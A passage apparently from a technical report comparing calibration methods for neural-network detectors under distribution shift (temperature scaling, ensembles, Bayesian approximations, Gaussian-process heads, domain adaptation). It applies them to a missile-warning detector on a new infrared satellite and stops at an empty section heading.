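Wang and Aitchison also note that EmpCov acts only on the input layer, while a complicated corruption may be easier to correct in a later layer. Their method, ShiftMatch, takes a batch of new images and rescales the features in every layer so that their averages and spatial correlations match those of the training data. If a single feature had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 6 in the new batch, a value of 42 becomes $10+2\times(42-30)/6=14$.

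ShiftMatch improved performance under the strongest corruption by 24.6% when applied to the HMC samples from the earlier study, and Wang and Aitchison call it perhaps the first Bayesian method to beat plain ensembles convincingly. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite even, because ShiftMatch uses a batch of corrupted test images and the plain ensembles didn't. Ensembles that used ShiftMatch also improved, by 12.4%. In missile warning, a large salvo in the batch would raise the batch's average brightness, and the rescaling would then remove part of the signal that distinguishes the launches.

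*Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks* (2022) moves the randomness from the weights to the hidden units by multiplying each unit's output by random noise. A corrupted image changes the outputs of every layer, so noise on those outputs resembles the effect of corruption more closely than noise on the weights does. The method also needs far fewer random variables. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, but only 2,000 noise variables if each unit has two.

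*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) criticizes the standard approach for using a posterior over the weights that doesn't depend on the input. Its method, VIDS, lets the distribution of the weights change with each new input, so that uncertainty rises for inputs far from the training data. The paper reports that VIDS has better accuracy and calibration than existing methods. But fitting VIDS requires shifted data as well as training data, so engineers would have to simulate the shift before a satellite launches.

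### Outputs that depend on distance

Posterior averaging doesn't directly measure how far an input is from the training data. When Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues paired familiar photographs with photographs of house numbers, their HMC network was more confident about the familiar one in 88% of pairs. A specialised method that measures distances between features told the two apart in 99% of pairs.

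A Gaussian process builds distance into the prediction. It assumes that inputs with similar features have similar logits, and its uncertainty grows as the features move away from those of the training examples. Take a simplified case with one training example, whose logit is known to be 6, and a prior with mean 0 and variance 20. At a distance $d$ from the example, a common choice of similarity is $k=e^{-d^2/2}$, and the logit has

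$$m=6k,\qquad v=20\,(1-k^2)$$

The launch probability is 0.998 at distance 0, 0.82 at 1, 0.57 at 2 and 0.51 at 3. The mean falls as the variance rises, so the probability falls toward one half instead of levelling off at a higher value.

Engineers usually replace the last layer of a neural network with the Gaussian process, so that the process measures distance between features rather than between images. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced a widely used version called SNGP, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process. SNGP needs only one run of one network per event, plus a small calculation for the variance. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later account of the method, argues that a detector should use both the size of the logit, which reflects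 distance to the decision boundary, and the variance, which reflects distance to the training data.

Distances between features are useful only if the network preserves differences between images. If a network recognises launches by brightness alone, a glint as bright as a launch in the training data has the same features as that launch. The distance between them is then zero, and the glint gets a launch probability of 99.8%. No output layer can correct this, because identical features always produce identical outputs.

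Spectral normalisation is SNGP's defence. It limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input. Many networks consist of residual blocks, which compute $h(x)=x+g(x)$. If $g$ never changes by more than $c$ times the change in its input, and $c$ is below 1, then

$$(1-c)\,\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|h(x)-h(x')\|\;\le\;(1+c)\,\|x-x'\|$$

Two different inputs therefore can't end up with the same features, but this guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $c=0.5$, ten blocks can shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size.

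Distance between images is also an imperfect guide to how unsure a detector should be. Unfamiliar terrain alters thousands of pixels and a faint plume only a few, so a detector could be very unsure about harmless snow but quite sure about an unfamiliar plume. If every image from a new satellite is far from the training images, even obvious launches will get probabilities near 50% until engineers retrain the detector.

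Kristiadi and colleagues tested networks with a Gaussian process at the end and no spectral normalisation. Their confidence on extreme noise was between 43% and 59%, compared with almost 100% for ordinary networks. But on realistic images of unfamiliar kinds, the Gaussian-process networks were more confident than the ordinary ones in seven of eight comparisons. For example, a Gaussian-process network trained on CIFAR-100 averaged 73% confidence on house numbers, compared with 53% for the ordinary version. One possible explanation is that the networks gave many unfamiliar photographs features similar to those of familiar ones, although Kristiadi and colleagues didn't examine the features.

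Satellite images may be prone to the same problem. Lehmann and colleagues added a Gaussian-process head to frozen encoders, which reduced overconfidence under severe cloud but worsened calibration on clean images. Under corruption, the features of encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images moved less than those of the other encoders but lost just as much task-relevant information. A head that measures novelty by distance between such features gets little indication that the image has degraded.

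## How the methods compare when tested on the same shifted data

Four large studies each tested several methods on the same shifted data, which allows a fairer comparison than separate studies of single methods. In three of them, ensembles generally reduced calibration error the most. A temperature fitted on clean data helped under mild shift, removed less of the error as the shift grew, and sometimes made calibration worse. The fourth study used satellite images, which are closer to a missile detector's data than ordinary photographs are. None of its methods came close to restoring calibration under heavy cloud.

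### Corrupted photographs

Ovadia and colleagues trained 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet and tested them on 80 corrupted copies of the test set, covering 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. The study is from 2019, so it doesn't include the large pretrained networks common now. The table gives the ECE over the 80 copies, and its lower-quartile and upper-quartile columns roughly represent mild and severe shift. The last column is the median Brier score, summed over the classes.

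| Method | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile | Brier score, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Dropout in the last layer only | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.723 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |

Temperature scaling removed almost half of the error at the lower quartile but only about a fifth at the upper quartile. The ensemble removed about three-fifths at the lower quartile and two-thirds at the upper. These shares are approximate because each method has its own quartiles, and the corrupted copies near a given quartile may differ between methods.

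Monte Carlo dropout had a lower ECE than the uncorrected network, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Its Brier score was worse because its predictions were less informative, most likely as a result of classifying fewer photographs correctly.

The ranking at the upper quartile was similar on the smaller CIFAR-10 photographs, where ECE was 0.288 without correction, 0.180 with temperature scaling, 0.174 with dropout and 0.110 with an ensemble. Dropout in the last layer alone didn't help (0.292). The ranking was quite different on handwritten digits. Variational inference was the least accurate method on clean digits and the best by a wide margin under strong shift, but Ovadia and colleagues had difficulty getting it to work on ImageNet. They warn that results on digits don't indicate how methods will rank on other data, which is a reason to discount studies that test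 a new method only on digits.

They also tested whether the ensemble did well only because it had more weights. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium or strong shift. Abe and colleagues later found that one wider network could match an ensemble of four. The two results may be compatible, because Abe and colleagues' claim is about single networks that do as well as the ensemble on clean data, and a network with doubled filters may not.

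### Two classes, and classes missing from training

An attack detector that classifies tracks from a few dozen features is much more like the network in another of Ovadia and colleagues' tests than like an ImageNet classifier. That network predicted whether someone would click on an online advertisement. The data covered 37 million advertisements, each described by 13 numbers and 26 categories, and about a quarter of the examples were clicks. To imitate shift, they replaced a growing share of the categories with random ones.

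Temperature scaling did worse than no correction, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 and the median Brier score from 0.385 to 0.391. This is probably because the network was slightly underconfident on clean data. The temperature fitted to that data would then be below 1, which makes every prediction more extreme and worsens calibration once shift has made the network overconfident.

The ensemble had the best median Brier score, 0.366, but its median ECE was 0.100, no better than that of the uncorrected model. Part of the reason is that the Brier score squares the gaps between predicted probability and observed frequency, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. Suppose a detector's predictions fall into two equal groups. If the gap is 0.10 in both, ECE is 0.10 and the reliability error, the part of the Brier score that measures calibration, is 0.010. If the gaps are 0.19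 and zero, ECE is slightly lower, at 0.095, but the reliability error is higher, at 0.018. Ovadia and colleagues found that the ensemble had a lower reliability error than the other methods over most of the range of shift, so it probably had fewer large gaps and more small ones. That would favour the ensemble for a detector whose worst errors matter most.

Under the strongest shifts, dropout overtook the ensemble. At the upper quartile, its Brier score was 0.393 against the ensemble's 0.395, and its ECE was 0.116 against 0.141. The published Brier scores appear to be sums over both classes. On that scale, forecasting the average click rate of 25% for every advertisement would score about 0.38, which is better than any of the networks scored in the worst quarter of the tests.

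Variational inference failed completely, with a Brier score of 0.512 and an NLL of 7.5 at every quartile. One would expect these scores from a network that always predicts "no click" with near certainty. Its ECE of 0.254 is about the share of clicks.

To see how classifiers handle unknown classes, Ovadia and colleagues trained them on DNA sequences from ten kinds of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 other kinds. Ensembles again did best, but they were right on less than 65% of the sequences to which they gave at least 90% confidence. That figure depends on how many of the sequences come from unknown bacteria, since the classifier can't be right about any of those.

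### Real changes of scanner, place and population

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 networks on eight tasks with shifts from real data. The tasks included recognising animals at new camera sites, reading chest X-rays from another hospital system and grading eye disease in patients from other countries. In the task most like switching to a new satellite, networks learned to assess breast density from one type of mammography scanner and were then tested on images from five others.

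Networks that started from a large pretrained model were clearly better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers applied. A further test indicated that the benefit came from the pretraining rather than the networks' larger size. Minderer and colleagues found that enlarging the pretraining dataset hardly affected calibration, but they compared different amounts of pretraining rather than pretraining with none.

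The most effective correction for single networks was to add images unrelated to the task to the held-out set, then fit the temperature as usual. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures and labelled each one with equal probabilities for all the classes. About one texture for every ten held-out images was a good compromise across most of the tasks. The method worked even for medical images, which look nothing like textures.

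A small calculation shows how adding textures to the held-out data can help under shift but hurt on clean data. The earlier detector, which gives every held-out event a logit of 6 or −6 and is right on 953 of 1,000, has a best temperature of 2. If it is just as certain about 100 added textures, the best temperature rises to about 2.6, and its confidence on every event falls from 95% to 91%. Under a new sensor condition where it is right 60% of the time, its overconfidence falls from 35 points to 31. But on clean data, where it had been well calibrated, it becomes underconfident by four points. Roschewitz and colleagues saw the same trade-off on several tasks, where the corrections that helped most under shift sometimes had a much higher error on clean images.

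Changing how a network is trained can have a similar effect to correcting its output. Label smoothing trains a two-class network towards a target such as 97.5% instead of 100%, and entropy regularisation adds a reward for less certain predictions. Before any correction, networks trained with both had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and about half the usual ECE on two of them. After a good correction, though, the choice of training loss made no consistent difference.

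Ensembles of pretrained networks gave the best results overall. Each ensemble combined three trained networks chosen at random. On shifted data, fitting a temperature to each member before averaging always gave a lower error than fitting a single temperature to the average. On clean data, fitting to the average gave the lower error for five tasks. This is probably because fitting to the average removes the underconfidence that averaging causes on clean data, which also removes some protection under shift.

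Adding textures often made ensembles worse on both clean and shifted data. Textures and averaging each lower confidence, so together they may lower it too far. Combining every method that works on its own could therefore produce a worse detector.

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) focused on Bayesian methods, which Roschewitz and colleagues left out. It used six tasks from WILDS, a collection of data sets with natural shifts, including animal photographs, satellite images and online comments. Combining Bayesian networks into ensembles generally improved accuracy and calibration by a significant margin.

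The exception was fine-tuning large language models, where variational inference in the last layer gave by far the best accuracy and SWAG gave the best calibration. Ensembles may have done less well there because all their members start from the same pretrained weights and end up too similar. Roschewitz and colleagues drew their members from a pool with several different pretrained models, which may be why their ensembles still worked well.

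Seligmann and colleagues also found that modern Bayesian approximations matched the predictions of the long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) runs more closely than deep ensembles did. This is weak evidence that the approximations are safer under shift, because HMC was inaccurate on corrupted photographs.

They also tested a data set of tissue images from different hospitals and found that much of the drop in performance came from batch normalisation in the networks, not from the new images themselves. Roschewitz and colleagues used tissue images from the same collection for one of their two binary tasks, so part of the calibration error on that task may be specific to networks with batch normalisation. The other binary task, chest X-rays, doesn't share this problem, but it combines a new scanner with a different rate of disease, so it isn't a clean test of covariate shift either.

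### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

Lehmann and colleagues froze their 16 image encoders and trained only the linear layer on top of each. They tested these classifiers on four collections of satellite and aerial images, adding simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. They fitted each temperature on 400 clean images.

Average accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 at cloud level 3 and 0.15 at level 5, where cloud covers the whole image. At level 3, sensor noise lowered accuracy to 0.15 and motion blur lowered it to 0.66. Confidence fell far less than accuracy. At cloud level 3, the average ECE was 0.400 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.241 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

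After temperature scaling, these figures were 0.403 and 0.251. The averages changed little, but individual encoders changed more, with ECE rising for ten of the 16 and falling for six. Swin-Tiny, which had performed best under cloud, had the largest rise, from about 0.09 to 0.16. It was almost certainly underconfident on clean images, so temperature scaling made it more confident and removed the margin that had protected it from overconfidence under cloud. The same mechanism would explain the advertising result. A temperature fitted on clean data can help under shift if the network starts out overconfident, but it makes calibration worse if the network starts out underconfident.

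Temperature scaling improved the average NLL under cloud, in apparent contrast to the ECE results, but nearly all of the improvement came from one encoder, Prithvi. Without Prithvi, the average change at level 3 is about zero.

Ensembles of five linear layers did somewhat better. At cloud level 3 they lowered ECE for 11 of 15 encoders, by an average of about 0.04 in the satellite group and 0.01 in the photograph group. The benefit didn't always last as the cloud thickened. For Prithvi, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at level 3 but raised it by 0.027 at level 5.

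A Gaussian-process head was the only method with a large effect under severe cloud, where it roughly halved overconfidence at similar accuracy. On clean images, however, it tripled ECE, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Lehmann and colleagues first tried a kernel based on the distance between features, but switched to a linear one because the results were unstable. With a linear kernel, uncertainty depends on the size and direction of the features instead of their distance from the training examples. The result therefore doesn't test the usual argument for Gaussian processes, that confidence should fall with distance from familiar data. Deliberately setting a high temperature would also reduce overconfidence while making calibration on clean images somewhat worse, and it would be a useful baseline for this head because it needs much less computation.

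Lehmann and colleagues also tested whether confidence could be used to choose which predictions a person should check. They set aside the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence and measured how much accuracy improved on the rest. The improvement shrank towards zero as the corruption grew, and for a few encoders accuracy fell slightly.

This test allows only small gains when accuracy is low. If a classifier is right on 34% of images, setting aside 10% of them can raise its accuracy by at most four points, even if all of those set aside are errors. At 15% accuracy the limit is less than two points. A better measure is how far the ordering by confidence is from the best possible ordering, where zero is perfect. This distance rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud level 3. Errors and correct answers had become much harder to tell apart by confidence, so lowering all the confidences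 together would not have solved the problem.

### Why ensembles helped less on the satellite images

On corrupted ImageNet photographs, ensembling removed about two-thirds of the calibration error at the upper quartile. For the satellite encoders under level 3 cloud, it removed about a tenth. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers built the ensembles.

Ovadia and colleagues trained ten complete networks from different random starts, so each could learn different features, which might react differently to blur or noise. Lehmann and colleagues built each ensemble from five members that share one frozen encoder. If cloud causes the encoder to give a picture of a harbour the features of a snowfield, all five members receive those features and are likely to make the same confident mistake.

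Different random starts also matter less for a linear layer than for a deep network. The usual training loss for a linear layer is convex, with a single lowest value, so layers trained to completion from different starts end up with nearly the same weights. Averaging them therefore changes very little. This explanation is an inference from the study's design, and confirming it would require testing ensembles of separately trained encoders on the same cloudy images.

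The ensemble helped a few encoders a lot, but some of that improvement may have come from a change of training algorithm. For one of these encoders, OLMo-Base, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.18 under the heaviest cloud, which is more than one would expect from averaging similar members. Lehmann and colleagues trained the single linear layers with L-BFGS but the ensemble members with AdamW. AdamW may have stopped at smaller weights, which give less extreme logits. If so, a single layer trained with AdamW would have shown some of the same improvement.

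The satellite results are therefore a good guide to a design in which several small classifiers share one large pretrained encoder, but they provide little evidence about an ensemble of fully separate detectors. The shared design uses fewer resources and is tempting for a satellite operator.

### Infrared, radar and radio data

Studies of military-style sensors support some of these findings, but the ones described here don't compare all the methods in the same test on a new sensor.

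The clearest support for ensembles comes from a study of radio signals. In *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification*, Yang and Sahay (2025) trained ensembles to recognise how a radio signal encodes its information, using one simulated data set with 11 types of signal and one recorded over the air with 24. They report better uncertainty estimates than earlier methods, including on weak signals and on signals altered to imitate unfamiliar conditions. They also write that Bayesian networks have been markedly less accurate than ordinary networks at this task.

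The altered signals are a poor substitute for a new receiver. Yang and Sahay changed each signal slightly in the direction that most increased a network's loss, which is a standard way to attack a classifier. Their formula calculates this direction from one member of the ensemble, so the other members may be less affected, whereas a new receiver would alter the signal for all of them. Their main measure of disagreement also needs care because it is a confidence interval for the members' average, which narrows as the ensemble grows even if the members disagree as much as before.

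In *Demonstrating confidence in RF machine learning systems*, Judah and Kuzdeba (2024) applied calibration methods to the same kind of radio task. They note that much research on radio classifiers is still limited to demonstrations or narrow scenarios that don't reflect real operating conditions.

*Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares calibration corrections on MSTAR, a set of 3,671 radar images collected for research on recognising targets. Isotonic regression and a Bayesian method that sorts predictions into bins helped little or made calibration worse. Both methods are flexible and need plenty of held-out data, and a few thousand images don't leave much after training. According to the paper, differences between training and test data are a serious problem for radar images, especially when the training set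 is small. These conditions also apply to a new sensor, but a correction's ranking on MSTAR doesn't show how well it would work on another radar.

The change of sensor can be extreme in infrared work. *Meta-UDA*, a 2021 paper on adapting detectors to thermal cameras, reports that detectors trained on ordinary colour images fail to find objects in thermal ones, and that labelled thermal images are scarce. The paper covers detection, not calibration, but it suggests that a network pretrained on photographs may need a lot of infrared data before it brings the benefit that Roschewitz and colleagues found.

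*The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of infrared person detection, points out that when a system also has to locate an object, its confidence is mixed up with how accurately it places the object and how much of the image is background. An ECE for whole images doesn't capture this. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors, adds that shift can make a detector overconfident or underconfident, and that the error can differ by class, object size and region. Calibration can also get worse even after engineers have successfully aligned the features of the old and new data. Many methods for adapting a detector treat its confident predictions on new images as correct labels, so miscalibration can lead the detector to train on its own mistakes.

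Some of the results on photographs should apply to any sensor. The limits of a temperature fitted on clean data should carry over because they follow from arithmetic, and averaging should still tend to lower confidence. Classifiers have also grown more overconfident under shift on photographs, medical images, satellite images and advertising data, so infrared detectors probably do too.

The size of each benefit is much less likely to carry over. An ensemble that cuts ECE by two-thirds on blurred photographs could cut it far less on plumes a few pixels wide, because its members may all rely on brightness when there is little else to use. It is less clear whether pretraining on photographs helps. In the satellite study, encoders pretrained on photographs had a lower average ECE than those pretrained on satellite and aerial images under all 15 combinations of corruption and severity. Pretraining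 on photographs can therefore be useful for a different kind of image, although the two groups of encoders also differed in design. Other satellite studies could help settle this, but few measure calibration. Lehmann and colleagues searched 152 papers that introduce pretrained models for satellite images and found none that reported a calibration measure.

### The methods side by side

The table combines results from different tests, so each figure is best compared with the uncorrected one beside it, not with other rows. The ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and advertising results come from Ovadia and colleagues. For these, the lower quartile represents mild shift and the upper quartile severe shift. The results under cloud come from Lehmann and colleagues, and the real-shift results come from Roschewitz and colleagues, who didn't divide them by severity.

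| Method | Data needed beyond the training set | Effect under mild shift | Effect under severe shift | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling on clean data | A few hundred labelled clean events | ImageNet ECE falls from 0.057 to 0.031 | ImageNet ECE falls from 0.164 to 0.129; no average gain under cloud; harmful on advertising data | One quick fit, almost nothing per event |
| Temperature scaling with unrelated images | The same, plus about a tenth as many unrelated images | Lower error than clean fitting for single networks on real shifts, often with a higher error on clean data | No separate result | One quick fit, almost nothing per event |
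| Ensemble of separate networks | None; labelled clean events if each member gets its own temperature | ImageNet ECE falls from 0.057 to 0.022 | ImageNet ECE falls from 0.164 to 0.053; better Brier score but no better ECE on advertising data | Training, storage and running time all grow with the number of members |
| Ensemble of linear layers on one encoder | None | Small and uneven gain under light cloud | ECE falls by about 0.04 for satellite encoders at cloud level 3; some encoders get worse | Several small layers, one run of the encoder |
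| Monte Carlo dropout | None | ImageNet ECE falls from 0.057 to 0.017 | ImageNet ECE falls from 0.164 to 0.109, with a slightly worse Brier score | One stored network, but many runs per event (128 on ImageNet) |
| Variational inference | None | CIFAR-10 ECE falls from 0.057 to 0.029 | CIFAR-10 ECE falls from 0.288 to 0.187; complete failure on advertising data | Twice the storage, many runs per event, difficult training |
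| Gaussian-process head | None | ECE on clean images rises from 0.036 to 0.108 | Overconfidence roughly halves under severe cloud | Slower and less reliable training, one run of the encoder |
| Starting from a pretrained network | A suitable pretrained network | Lower error than training from scratch on real shifts | No separate result | Often a larger network to store and run |

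## Choosing and using a method for an attack detector on a new sensor

No method can guarantee calibrated probabilities on a new sensor whose data don't overlap the training data. The best choice depends on whether engineers have labelled launches from the sensor, unlabelled recordings, data from similar sensors, or no relevant data. Any remaining error can grow when a warning centre combines the detector's probability with other evidence.

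### Two worlds that no existing data can tell apart

Suppose a new infrared satellite records a kind of signal that no earlier satellite could have recorded. In world A, every such signal is a launch, while in world B, every one is sunlight on cloud. All past data are the same in both worlds, so engineers would build the same detector in both, and it would give these signals the same launch probability $p$. That probability is wrong by $1-p$ in world A and by $p$ in world B. These errors add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. Temperature scaling, an ensemble or a Bayesian approximation can change $p$, but none of them can make it right in both worlds. Collecting more unlabelled signals doesn't help either, because they look the same in both.

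*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves a version of this for accuracy. In one of its examples, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The training inputs are all odd-numbered points with the label 0, and the new inputs are all even-numbered points. The correct labels for the new inputs could be all 0 or all 1. In at least one of these two cases, any given learning method has at least a 50% chance of misclassifying at least half of the new inputs.

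Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no point appears in both data sets and so no point changes its label. Knowing that the relation between input and label is unchanged therefore does not help where nobody has observed that relation. The problem remains even when the new data closely resemble the old, because the odd and even points can be arbitrarily close together.

Ben-David and colleagues compare three assumptions: that the old and new inputs are similar, that a single rule classifies both accurately, and that the shift is a covariate shift. Earlier work had shown that the first two together are enough for learning to succeed. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift and only one of the other two are not enough. Engineers can measure the similarity of two satellites' images without labels. Checking whether one rule works for both is harder, and *A survey on domain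 adaptation theory* (2020) notes that it usually requires at least some labelled data from the new source.

These are worst-case results, and real satellites have physics in common. A rocket plume is hot, and the rocket accelerates, so any infrared satellite with a clear view should record some trace of both. A world in which every hot, accelerating source is a reflection is logically possible, but engineers can reasonably ignore it. Every method for a new sensor relies on ruling out some possible worlds like this, and its results are only as good as the reasons for ruling them out. (Correcting for a change in how common attacks are takes an assumption too, as *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) notes.)

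Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under strong assumptions, the number of samples required for domain adaptation can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of those samples can be unlabelled, which makes them much easier to collect.

### When the new satellite has recorded labelled launches

With labelled launches from the new satellite, engineers can train an ensemble of networks on the old and new events together, then fit a correction on new events kept out of training. If the detector mistakes many harmless events for launches, Platt scaling is a better choice than temperature scaling because it can move a probability from above one half to below it. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David and colleagues, 2010) shows how to weight the two data sets during training.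 The best weighting depends on how much the data sets differ, their sizes and how flexible the classifier is.

This approach assumes that the labelled launches resemble the ones that matter. Engineers can test that by leaving one launch site or rocket type out when they fit the correction, then checking the corrected probabilities for alarms from that site or rocket type. If those probabilities average 95% but only 60% of the alarms are launches, the correction doesn't work even for other launches that the same satellite recorded.

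Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, worked out how many labels a related task takes. They studied prediction sets, which list every answer that a classifier can't rule out. For an attack detector, the set is "launch", "no launch" or both. Suppose the set has to include the right answer for at least 90% of launches and, separately, at least 90% of harmless events. With $K$ classes, a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$ and a permitted chance $\delta$ that the whole procedure fails, their method needs at least

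$$m = \frac{\log(\delta/2K)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

labelled events of each class, rounded up. With two classes, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is 42 launches and 42 harmless events. With fewer than 42 launches, the method has to include "launch" in every set, which is safe but useless. Covering 95% of each class takes 86.

These numbers are the minimum for a usable answer. The number of labels needed to estimate the threshold to within an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes about four times as many labels.

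The time needed to collect 42 launches depends on which publicly available rate is used. The earlier account of false tracks implies about five real events a month, so collecting 42 would take more than eight months. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) cites six to 20 missiles in a single quiet shift at Buckley Space Force Base, which would supply 42 in at most seven such shifts. The two rates are probably counts of different things.

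### What civil and test launches can check

Announced space launches and missile tests can reveal launches that the detector missed. A 2011 US Strategic Command instruction on missile warning, described by Hayes, sorts domestic and cooperative launches by whether American sensors will probably detect them and whether they could become reportable events. The instruction was released in redacted form in 2018, and newer rules may have replaced it. Engineers could check the detector's output against a list of launches sorted this way. If the new satellite should have seen an announced launch but the detector gave it a probability of 2%, engineers would easily spot the error, which they would never find by checking only the detector's alarms.

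Announced launches differ from an attack in their sites, rockets and numbers, and also in weather and the use of decoys. Space companies postpone launches in bad weather, so their rockets rarely rise through the thick cloud that an attacker might have to accept. An attacker would also be more likely to use decoys. A detector could therefore be well calibrated on 100 civil launches and still be badly wrong about a small missile under cloud.

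Civil launches also can't test the probability of an attack. The instruction separates detection (distinguishing a launch from noise such as the aurora or solar glare) from discrimination (deciding whether the launch threatens the United States or its interests). Civil launches are good tests of detection but not of discrimination, because they are all harmless and so can't show whether events given a 90% attack probability are attacks nine times in ten. It would therefore be sensible to have the detector estimate only the probability of a launch, and to leave threat assessment to trajectory calculations and human analysts.

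### When the new satellite has recorded only unlabelled data

The most promising source of information is an old satellite that watches the same scenes at the same time. If the old satellite's detector is reliable, engineers can use its verdicts as labels for events that both satellites see. They can also use pairs of images without any labels, as Doula (2026), in *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, proposes:

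1. Train a network on the pairs to convert an old satellite's image into the image that the new satellite would have recorded.
2. Convert the old satellite's labelled events.
3. Use the converted events to set the threshold for the new detector's prediction sets.
4. Compare the detector's confidence on converted images with its confidence on real new images. If it is less confident on the real ones, make the sets more cautious.

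The last step subtracts the measured gap, plus a margin for sampling error, from the permitted miss rate. If engineers compare 1,000 converted images with 1,000 real ones, the margin at 95% confidence is 9.4 percentage points. A permitted miss rate of 10% then shrinks to at most 0.6%, which makes the sets very conservative even if the conversion is perfect. With 10,000 images of each kind, the margin is 3.0 points.

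Doula tested the method on corrupted photographs and on pairs of radar and colour satellite images, and reports that the prediction sets reliably included the right answer about as often as intended. The method assumes that any gap in how often the detector is right shows up as a gap in its confidence. If the detector gives 99% confidence both to converted launches and to a new kind of glint, the confidence check misses the problem. For an attack detector, most image pairs would also show only cloud and terrain, so the network might convert plumes badly. The guarantee covers prediction sets, though engineers could also fit a temperature on the converted events.

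Doula also proves that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without one, a method that includes the right answer 90% of the time in every possible world must, in the worst case, return at least 1.8 of the two possible answers on average, which means returning both "launch" and "no launch" for most events.

If there are no paired images, engineers can reweight the old labelled events, provided the old data include scenes like the new ones. Ben-David and colleagues give two examples with identical old data and identical unlabelled new data. In one, reweighting reduces the error rate almost to zero while ordinary training gets every new case wrong. In the other, the results are reversed. Engineers therefore can't tell from the available data whether reweighting will do better than ordinary training.

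Another option is to treat the detector's own predictions on new images as correct labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) found in an experiment that prediction sets built this way included the correct label less often as the shift grew. A correction helped but made the sets larger. However, the experiment assumed that the classifier's loss on the new data was known, and computing that loss requires the missing labels.

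Aligning the features of old and new images is also risky. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a classifier fails on the new data despite matching features and a low error on the old data. Suppose half the images from each satellite show plumes and half show glints. Matching the new glints to the old plumes, and the new plumes to the old glints, makes the two sets of features look just as similar as the correct alignment does.

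Without paired images, the safest choice is probably an ensemble of separate networks with temperatures fitted on old data, since ensembles did best in most comparisons on shifted data. But these temperatures can make calibration on the new data worse, so they need checking. One check is to run the detector on images from a region and period with no known launches. If its launch probabilities there add up to 40, it has predicted about 40 launches that almost certainly didn't happen.

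### When only related sensors have data

Before the satellite launches, engineers may have data from several similar satellites. They can train an ensemble on all of this data and look for a correction that works on each satellite separately. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) found that a temperature fitted on pooled data sets didn't calibrate the classifier on the individual data sets. Its own method, designed for good calibration on every data set, also did better on data sets that weren't used to fit it.

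Data from related sources can improve calibration more than unlabelled data from the new source. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* calibrated a classifier on several related data sets, using no data from the new one. On pictures of everyday objects in different styles, its ECE was 8.86 percentage points lower than that of leading methods designed for adapting to a new data set. Satellites may differ from one another in other ways than drawings and photographs do, so the benefit may not be the same size for them.

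Keeping a separate detector for each old satellite and averaging their outputs can also fail. The survey on domain adaptation describes a case in which every classifier is perfect on its own data, yet a fixed weighted average of them is wrong half the time on a mixture of the same data, because the average includes each classifier's output even on inputs it never learned to classify. Giving each classifier more weight on the inputs most typical of its own data solves this for mixtures, but the weights would mean little on images unlike those from any old satellite.

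All these methods assume that the new satellite differs from the old ones in much the same way as they differ from one another. Leaving out each old satellite in turn and testing the method on it can show that the method fails even on similar satellites. But if the old satellites are all geosynchronous, passing this test is much weaker evidence that the method will work on the first satellite in low orbit than on another geosynchronous one.

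### When there are no relevant data

For the first sensor of a new kind, engineers may have only simulations. They can train an ensemble on simulated scenes, varying the assumed plumes, backgrounds and sensor noise, and use its output to decide which events people should look at first. Treating that output as a probability would be a mistake. The detector could instead leave unfamiliar events unclassified, but it would first have to recognise them as unfamiliar.

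*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* describes its method as giving well-calibrated predictions without any information about the new data. This may be true when overconfidence comes from fine image detail, which the method filters out during training, but by the two-worlds argument it can't be true for every new sensor. The method would fail on a sensor that makes glints look like plumes in their overall shape.

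No test can show that the simulations are wrong about the satellite until it is in orbit. Failures should start to appear in its first recordings of cloud, fires and sea, so it would be wise to keep the detector's output out of warning assessments while those recordings are being collected.

### How a wrong probability spreads

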